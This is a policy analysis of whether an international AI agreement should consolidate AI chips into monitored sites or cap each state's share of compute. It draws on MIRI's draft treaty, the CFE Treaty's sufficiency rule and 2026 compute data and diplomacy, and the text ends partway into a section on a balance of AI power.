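# Spreading or concentrating AI computing power under an international agreement

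## What an agreement would have to decide about the location of AI chips

Governments that agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need something to count. The usual candidate is the AI chip, a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Specialists call the computing power that these chips supply "compute". If an agreement limits compute, the parties must also decide where the chips may be located and how much of the total any one state may hold.

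Proposals differ widely on where AI chips should be located. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, would move the chips into a small number of monitored sites. Other proposals would cap each state's share, much as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited each state to about a third of the heavy weapons it covered. Another option is to spread jointly owned sites among several states. Some critics oppose any agreed allocation.

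### Why compute is the input to count

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can give away a copy and still have their own. Inspectors can measure computing power by adding up the known speeds of the chips. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production.

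The evidence for that last reason has grown since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production is limiting the growth of computing power in 2026 because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A state that gave up chips under an agreement and then changed its mind could not easily replace them.

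Chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. At an assumed price of 30,000 dollars a chip, that site held 3 billion dollars' worth of processors.

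Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. An agreement based on compute would therefore cover the largest general-purpose systems but miss some dangerous models that need less of it.

Computing power can be counted in FLOP and in H100 chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP gives the size of a training run. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which corresponds to a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed, one chip would therefore need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to complete a run of that size, and a thousand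 chips would need about 28 hours, which is why developers want chips in bulk. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100's. In the third quarter of 2026 the chip firm Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

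Negotiators would have to agree on the unit in which to set a limit. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, reports that China has 18 per cent of the AI chips supplied since 2022 but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. A limit on the number of chips would therefore weigh almost twice as heavily on China as a limit in H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a finished model is in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling in H100-equivalents could therefore leave considerable room for growth in what the chips can do.

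### Sites, states and control

The parties would have to decide how many sites may hold AI chips, how to divide the compute among states, and who owns or controls it. They could make these three decisions separately, though arguments about location tend to combine them.

Consolidation means moving AI chips into a small number of declared sites, which are data centres that a state reports to the other parties and opens to their monitoring. Dispersal means dividing compute among states so that none holds a dominant part, for instance through a share cap, which limits the fraction of all compute under the agreement that any one state may hold. Control of a site is separate from both, because the state where the site stands (the host state) need not own it.

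An agreement could both consolidate chips into a few sites and disperse them among several states. If four states each held 5 million H100-equivalents, and each kept them all at five declared sites, inspectors would have only twenty sites to watch, and no state would have more than a quarter of the total.

| Sites in each state | Division among states | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | One or two states hold nearly everything | Host state | Consolidation without dispersal |
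| Few | Equal shares | Each state controls its own sites | Consolidation and dispersal |
| Few | Equal shares | Several states own each site jointly | Consolidation and dispersal, with no sole owner |
| Many | Equal shares | Each state, or private firms | Dispersal without consolidation |
| Many | One state holds most | Mostly private firms | Neither, and close to the position today |

Control is the hardest of these to define. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where firms have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. A government has some influence over firms headquartered in its country and plants on its soil, but Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection alone establishes government control.

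Companies also often use chips they do not own, sometimes in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train and run them on. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 comes from chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. For compute suited to training the most advanced models, it puts the rented share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

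If a Chinese laboratory rents chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia, an agreement could count those chips towards Malaysia's total by territory, the United States' by ownership, or China's by use. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest expressing the difference as a ratio of the compute a nation controls to all the compute it uses, including from foreign sources. They compare reliance on foreign compute to flying military aircraft from another country's airfield, since a state can lose access to either. The measure is notional, and they have not yet calculated it for any state. The drafters of a share cap would still have to decide whether to count compute rented abroad, because a cap on the chips within a state's borders would not limit it.

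### Three tests

Any combination of sites, shares and control can be judged by what it does to race risk, seizure risk and verification cost.

Race risk is the danger that fear of falling behind pushes states to build advanced AI faster and less safely. It depends largely on how compute is divided among states, but whether a more equal division raises or lowers the risk is disputed. An unequal division may frighten the weaker side into hurrying, while an equal one may encourage every state to race because each has a chance of coming first.

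Seizure risk is the danger that a host state, an operator or an outsider takes control of a site and uses it against the agreement. Legal ownership offers limited protection, because the host state has police and soldiers nearby no matter who owns the site.

Verifying that the parties comply takes money and inspectors, and it exposes secrets. More sites generally require more inspectors. But a single team visiting a very large site could have access to the work of many firms and agencies, so the exposure of secrets doesn't simply increase with the number of sites.

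An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a single enormous data centre would be cheap to inspect but very tempting to seize.

### Where the chips are now

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and domestic production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead seems to be growing. According to yearly figures relayed by Banyan Hill, the US share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The European Union had less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

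An older estimate is similar for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent, based on some 500 known systems that it estimated covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is thin and China discloses little. The drop from 15 per cent to the newer estimate of 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share fell, because the two estimates use different methods.

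Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. World compute was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The gap between the low and high estimates is therefore almost 9 per cent of the world total, nearly as large as China's whole estimated share. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not the compute that Chinese customers rent elsewhere.

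The largest sites differ greatly in size. Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world, and in September 2026 put it at about 946 megawatts. In November, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than the single cluster that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips.

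Private firms own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That figure is close to the share located in the US, but it measures ownership rather than location, and these companies also run data centres abroad.

A cap on any country's share of AI computing power would affect the United States first and most. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the current stock, even a generous cap of one half would let it keep only as much as the 28 per cent held by the rest of the world. It would have to give up about three-fifths of its compute, assuming other countries' holdings stayed the same. If it froze its holdings instead, the rest of the world would have to increase its compute about 2.6-fold to match them. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing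 power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so a freeze that sent new chips to other countries could even out the shares within a few years. The same growth would quickly make any cap written as a fixed number of chips out of date.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely except in their names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

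The agenda became somewhat clearer in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and a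 further meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

None of these published terms limits where AI chips may be located or what share of them a state may hold, and no government appears to have proposed such a limit for an international agreement. Governments have regulated location through national rules. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk explains that it applies to any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so American officials have in effect chosen to count chips by who controls the company using them rather than by where the chips are. The same rule also requires licences based on destination, for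 advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

On 20 November, Trump said that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If this became policy, it would keep the chips of the world's largest owners in the United States and would probably raise the US share of compute.

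## The case for gathering chips into a few monitored sites

The most detailed proposal for consolidation is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains a complete draft agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody yet knows how to make such a system share human aims, and that a failure could kill everyone. The halt might have to last for decades, and they concede that governments lacked the political will for it in 2025.

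The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the technical body's work to an international agency but keeps the rules for chips.

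The case for gathering the chips is mostly practical, because inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is. With present hardware they also need to be near it, since a determined state could defeat remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away, and that until then the only feasible alternative to consolidation is to destroy the world's existing AI chips. Consolidation would also make it easier for other states to disable the chips if a government broke the agreement, which might deter governments from breaking it.

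### How much training the agreement would allow

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. The developer must first show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. They may approve only techniques on an agreed list, and the technical body can halt a run if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Developers may keep using models of any size that predate the agreement, but may give them no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

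These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the maximum. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the maximum would cost around a million dollars. Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

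MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late, whereas they can estimate the FLOP before they start. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to produce a superintelligence, so MIRI would rather set the limit too low than too high. It still calls the 10²⁴ FLOP limit a gamble, since that might be enough to produce one.

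### Finding, moving, tracking and monitoring the chips

Governments would begin by locating the chips already in their territory. They would require owners to report every cluster above a certain size, compare the reports with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and inspect suspicious buildings. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. Governments could also pay owners to come forward, and buy broken chips so that nobody could secretly repair them. The coalition's other members would check the results with their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect these checks to matter a great deal, because the United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding chips.

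Article V requires each state to bring its "covered chip clusters" into declared sites within 120 days. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips share a location, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would qualify. Each state would give the technical body a register of its clusters, including locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

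Under the draft, states should keep the number of sites low enough for inspectors to monitor them all, but there is no fixed limit. The technical body could order further mergers. Inspectors might, for instance, need to be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so "a few" sites could well mean several hundred worldwide.

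New chips sent to unmonitored sites would undo this consolidation, so inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. They would have few factories to watch. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories in the world make all the processors for AI chips, though he called this hard to confirm. China's own production is a partial exception. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

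The coalition would normally approve chip sales between its members and refuse sales to outsiders, which gives states a reason to join. It would be stricter about the machines that make chips, because a state could join the agreement, use them to build up a chip industry and then leave, whereas a chip is useful for only a few years. The Executive Council could also limit the world's yearly output of chips.

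At the declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference. Slower cables would therefore prevent a site from training large models while still letting it serve customers. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operator's declared computations to see whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive checks, although Scher and colleagues worry that other parties might find this unfair.

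The focus on training is based on the models of August 2025, which did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through everyday use. Developers have since released stronger models. If any of them can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Why sixteen chips

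The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

At this rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about 731 days. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of runs that exceed the lower limit, because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far been harmless.

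They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

A lower limit would make cheating slower, but governments would have to find even smaller clusters. In his August 2025 talk, Scher described an earlier draft with a limit of 8 H100-equivalents, at which a prohibited run would take four years. The published draft doubled the limit to 16 but lists 8 as a possible future revision. Even 16 may be too small to enforce, and MIRI admits that authorities probably could not monitor clusters of that size reliably. The limit would make a prohibited run impractically slow for anyone who stayed within it, but inspectors might not find everyone who exceeded it.

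The shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference keeps both training limits and the figure of 16, but MIRI changed the definition of a covered cluster that year. The original definition limited arithmetic speed but not memory, and an evader could have exploited this by pooling chips at many distant sites for one training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either limit now counts. This lowers the number of chips an owner can keep unmonitored if they have more memory than an H100 at the same speed. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

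### What would stay where it is

The draft would consolidate chips without moving all of them. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands if their owners accepted monitoring. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would normally become declared sites once they had cameras, seals and guards, and only those that nobody could secure would have to give up their chips. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, but their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, much as customers of cloud companies already do.

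The United States and China would also keep their present shares, leaving the roughly sevenfold gap between them in place. Each country would gather its own chips into fewer sites on its own territory. The Executive Council's power to limit production applies to the world total and does not divide it between countries.

The agreement would still remove much of the American advantage. Neither the United States nor China could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can do that much training in under two weeks, so having millions more chips would no longer produce better models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The two countries would also have equal votes on the Executive Council. But the United States could serve about seven times as many users as China with the same models, and if the agreement collapsed,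 it would resume training with about seven times China's compute. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to worry about that second advantage, especially if they doubted the agreement would last.

### Starting with the largest sites

Article V gives states 120 days to deal with every covered cluster at once. The commentary suggests they could instead start with the largest. In its example, states would have 10 days to declare all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and so on. Intelligence services would have time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters. Scher and colleagues compare this phased approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

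A staged schedule would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A government could split up a large cluster before its deadline and move the chips to smaller sites with later deadlines. The draft prohibits this, but inspectors would have to catch it happening.

An appendix to the draft has a second, faster timetable. The table below compares that timetable's deadlines with how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the two training limits, under the same assumptions as before.

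| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

For sizes from 10,000 chips down to 16, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of exactly the size shown could finish a prohibited run begun on the first day. Larger clusters in the same band could finish well before their deadline. One with 9,000 chips, for example, would need 1.3 days but would have until day 10. A single run of that size would do little harm, since dozens of models trained with more computation are already in use. The greater danger is that the chips disappear during those ten days.

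The appendix includes measures to prevent this. Governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement took effect. On the first day, owners would have to report every covered cluster, whatever its registration deadline. Officials would also go to the major data centres that day to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large sites, so inspectors could quickly monitor most of them. They would have up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V.

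### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to find existing chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Some people would question this need, since manufacturers are producing new chips so fast that today's stock will soon be a small part of the total, and new production is much easier to monitor. But if governments missed just 1 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, and someone gathered those 150,000 H100-equivalents into a single cluster, they could complete a prohibited training run in about two hours. They could match the largest training runs known in late 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 39 days.

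Small owners' main complaint would be losing hardware they bought legally. Scher and colleagues answer that owners could still use their chips remotely, and that governments could offer compensation or subsidised electricity. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment already allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. This reply works well for hobbyists, hardly any of whom own enough chips to be affected. University laboratories and start-ups would be affected more, because they would have to move their machines to someone else's building, let inspectors watch what they ran, and wait for American and Chinese approval before training a model that needs more than 10²² FLOP.

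The limit of 16 chips can also look needlessly strict. At 16-bit precision and half of full speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of late 2025, and those runs did not cause a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would still need about 50 years. On this view, the agreement could raise the limit to 64 chips without any real danger.

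The disagreement is mostly about which training run the limit should prevent. MIRI wants to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which are 1/500 the size of the largest ones. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips could complete such a run in six months. MIRI chose that target partly because it expected the agreement to take effect a year or two later, when better algorithms would have made a run of that size more productive. It also thinks that current frontier models may be close to dangerous abilities, so it wants new models to stay below that level. Someone who thinks frontier models leave a wide margin of safety could reasonably accept a limit of 64 chips.

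Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about 5 H100s could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single H100 would be more than enough after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so after four or five years inspectors would have to worry about machines in people's homes. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

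Scher and colleagues respond by proposing restrictions on research as well as chips. States would prohibit or closely supervise work on more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, while research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats chip controls and research restrictions as the two pillars of the agreement, because AI could still progress through data and algorithms if only chips were controlled. It leaves open which research to prohibit. The research pillar is the weaker one because a small group can test a new idea on ordinary computers, and Scher called verifying a research ban one of the weak points in the plan. If the ban failed, consolidating chips would delay AI progress by a few years at most.

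*The Closing Window* (2026) raises a related doubt. It argues that limits on training work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the limit stay harmless. Lowering the size limit would make chips harder to track and the tracking more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more sweeping objection from Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and believes that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Scher and colleagues would probably answer that large training runs still depend on expensive, specialised chips, which governments can control without touching other computers, but that answer becomes less convincing as the cluster needed for training shrinks.

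Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. It centralises AI hardware and has officials monitor training runs and track researchers, and a government could misuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Governments already use similar powers to inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states could limit abuse.

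The comparison will convince readers who think superintelligence is near and that a handful of people could control it. Those who think it is decades away will see a definite expansion of state power in exchange for protection from a speculative danger. The draft includes little about domestic safeguards, and its international checks are weakest for the two leading powers, the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because such inspections need the consent of the whole Executive Council.

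The last objection is that the plan does too little. It leaves millions of AI chips in working order, so a government that openly abandoned the agreement could start a large training run almost at once. Breakout time, the interval between an open breach and a result that gives the violator a serious advantage, might be too short for anyone to intervene. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that good monitoring and a firm political response would be enough.

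Plan A, a more recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, takes the same risk. As described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips, and all training would take place in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that such a deal holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Consolidation would give them more time, because inspectors who already know where the chips are can notice a violation sooner. But both countries would keep enough working chips to resume training within days, and the United States would still have far more of them.

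## The case for capping any one state's share

The MIRI draft would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. A share cap would address that imbalance directly. The nearest precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990.

### How the treaty limited the strongest state

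The treaty covered five types of weapon located between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It set the same limit on each type for both alliances, such as 20,000 tanks each. Article VI, known as the sufficiency rule, added a limit for individual states. Its stated objective, in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, is that no state should have "more than approximately one-third" of the weapons in the area. According to an article-by-article analysis also published by the federation, negotiators wanted to stop any one state from building up an overwhelming superiority in the weapons most useful for a large surprise attack.

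| Weapon | Total for both alliances | Limit for any one state | Limit as share of total | Soviet allowance, 1990 | Next-largest allowance, 1990 | Russian allowance, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 13,150 | 4,166 (Germany) | 6,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 20,000 | 5,372 (United States) | 11,480 |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 13,175 | 3,523 (Turkey) | 6,415 |
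| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% | 5,150 | 900 (Germany and United Kingdom) | 3,450 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,500 | 518 (United States) | 890 |

"One third" was approximate, since the limits on aircraft and helicopters were about 38 per cent. The fraction applied to the weapons of both alliances together. Each alliance could have half the total, so a state with a third of the total had two-thirds of its own alliance's allowance. If the fraction had applied within each alliance, the Soviet Union could have kept only about 6,700 tanks.

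The two sides had bargained over the figure, and a British minister, William Waldegrave, explained their positions to Parliament in March 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The West wanted a limit of 30 per cent, which would have given the Soviet Union 60 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's allowance. The East wanted 35 to 40 per cent, which would have given the Soviet Union 70 to 80 per cent. The negotiators settled between the two positions for ground weapons and within the Eastern range for aircraft and helicopters.

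The rule fell almost entirely on the Soviet Union. In 1989 more than half of the tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers in Europe were Soviet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Proposes Big Cuts in Its Conventional Forces*, and Western governments designed their cap to bring that share below a third. Soviet officials at first denounced the idea as unfairly harsh, but in May 1989 they accepted it and offered limits that would require them to give up 17,580 tanks on top of the cuts they had already announced. A Pentagon consultant said that, apart from a limit on helicopters, the Soviet numbers were "a severe limitation on themselves and nobody else". An American defence official thought the offer showed how urgently Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending.

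Article VI set only an upper limit. Each alliance also had to divide its total among its members and tell the other side how much each could have. The treaty's drafters wanted to be able to blame a particular state if an alliance exceeded its total. A state could raise its allowance with 90 days' notice, but if the alliance had already allocated its whole total, another member had to accept an equal cut. No state could unilaterally take another's unused allowance.

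Governments had to complete a quarter of the reductions within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 and all of them within 40, and they could not refuse inspectors who came to watch. Giveh and Kimball (2023), in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*, credit the treaty with eliminating more than 72,000 pieces of military equipment and ending the Soviet Union's numerical advantage.

### What happened when the alliances changed

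The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and its successor states had to divide its allowance. In January 1992 Russia asked for two-thirds of the Soviet ground weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the other states, Ukraine above all, refused. They settled in Tashkent that May. The *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 1992) gave Russia just over half of the ground weapons. Its 6,400 tanks were 16 per cent of the European total. Even in combat aircraft, where its share was largest, it could have only 25 per cent. The treaty came into force in November 1992, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, and by then the one-third limit no longer constrained any state.

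Former members of the Warsaw Pact were soon asking to join NATO. The treaty still divided Europe into two groups with equal totals, but one group no longer existed as an alliance. *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) describes how Russia tried to adapt the sufficiency rule to this situation. In 1996, Russia proposed a cap on the combined forces of any alliance with a joint military command, a definition only NATO met.

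NATO refused a collective cap, which would have required existing members to cut their own forces to make room for new members each time the alliance grew. Zellner and Dunay think Russia intended this, and that a second round of enlargement would have been unlikely under such a rule. NATO instead offered to lower its members' national limits by a total of about 10,000 weapons. This was a modest concession, because its members were already about 20,000 weapons below their limits. Russia dropped its demand in July 1997.

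Another dispute from those years concerned the treaty's separate limits on forces near Europe's northern and southern edges. Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting its limit there. In response, the other parties redrew the zone and raised the number of ground weapons Russia could keep in the original area from 4,360 to 7,900. They wanted Russia's cooperation on NATO enlargement, and a large state that had missed its target was in a good position to bargain.

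The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Tractatenblad, 1999) deletes Article VI and replaces the old limits with two ceilings for each state. A national ceiling covers the weapons a state owns anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling covers the ground weapons on its soil, including those of foreign forces. Drafters of a compute cap could use the same two ceilings for chips that a company in one country owns and keeps in another.

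The new version never took effect. Giveh and Kimball recount that the United States and its allies would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty and stopped sharing data and observing the limits. It gave notice in June 2023 that it would withdraw, effective 7 November (Karlsen, 2023, *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty*). The United States then suspended its own obligations from 7 December, citing both the withdrawal and Russia's war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension*).

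The sufficiency rule did not cause this collapse, since it had not constrained any state for three decades. It served its purpose in 1990, when the strongest state agreed to cut its holdings. But it limited only individual states, so it did not help the weaker side once the main worry became the growth of an alliance.

### The argument for a balance of AI power

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets out the case for preventing any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. The study was written for ARIA, a British government research agency. Most of it is about a proposed security device inside each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules.

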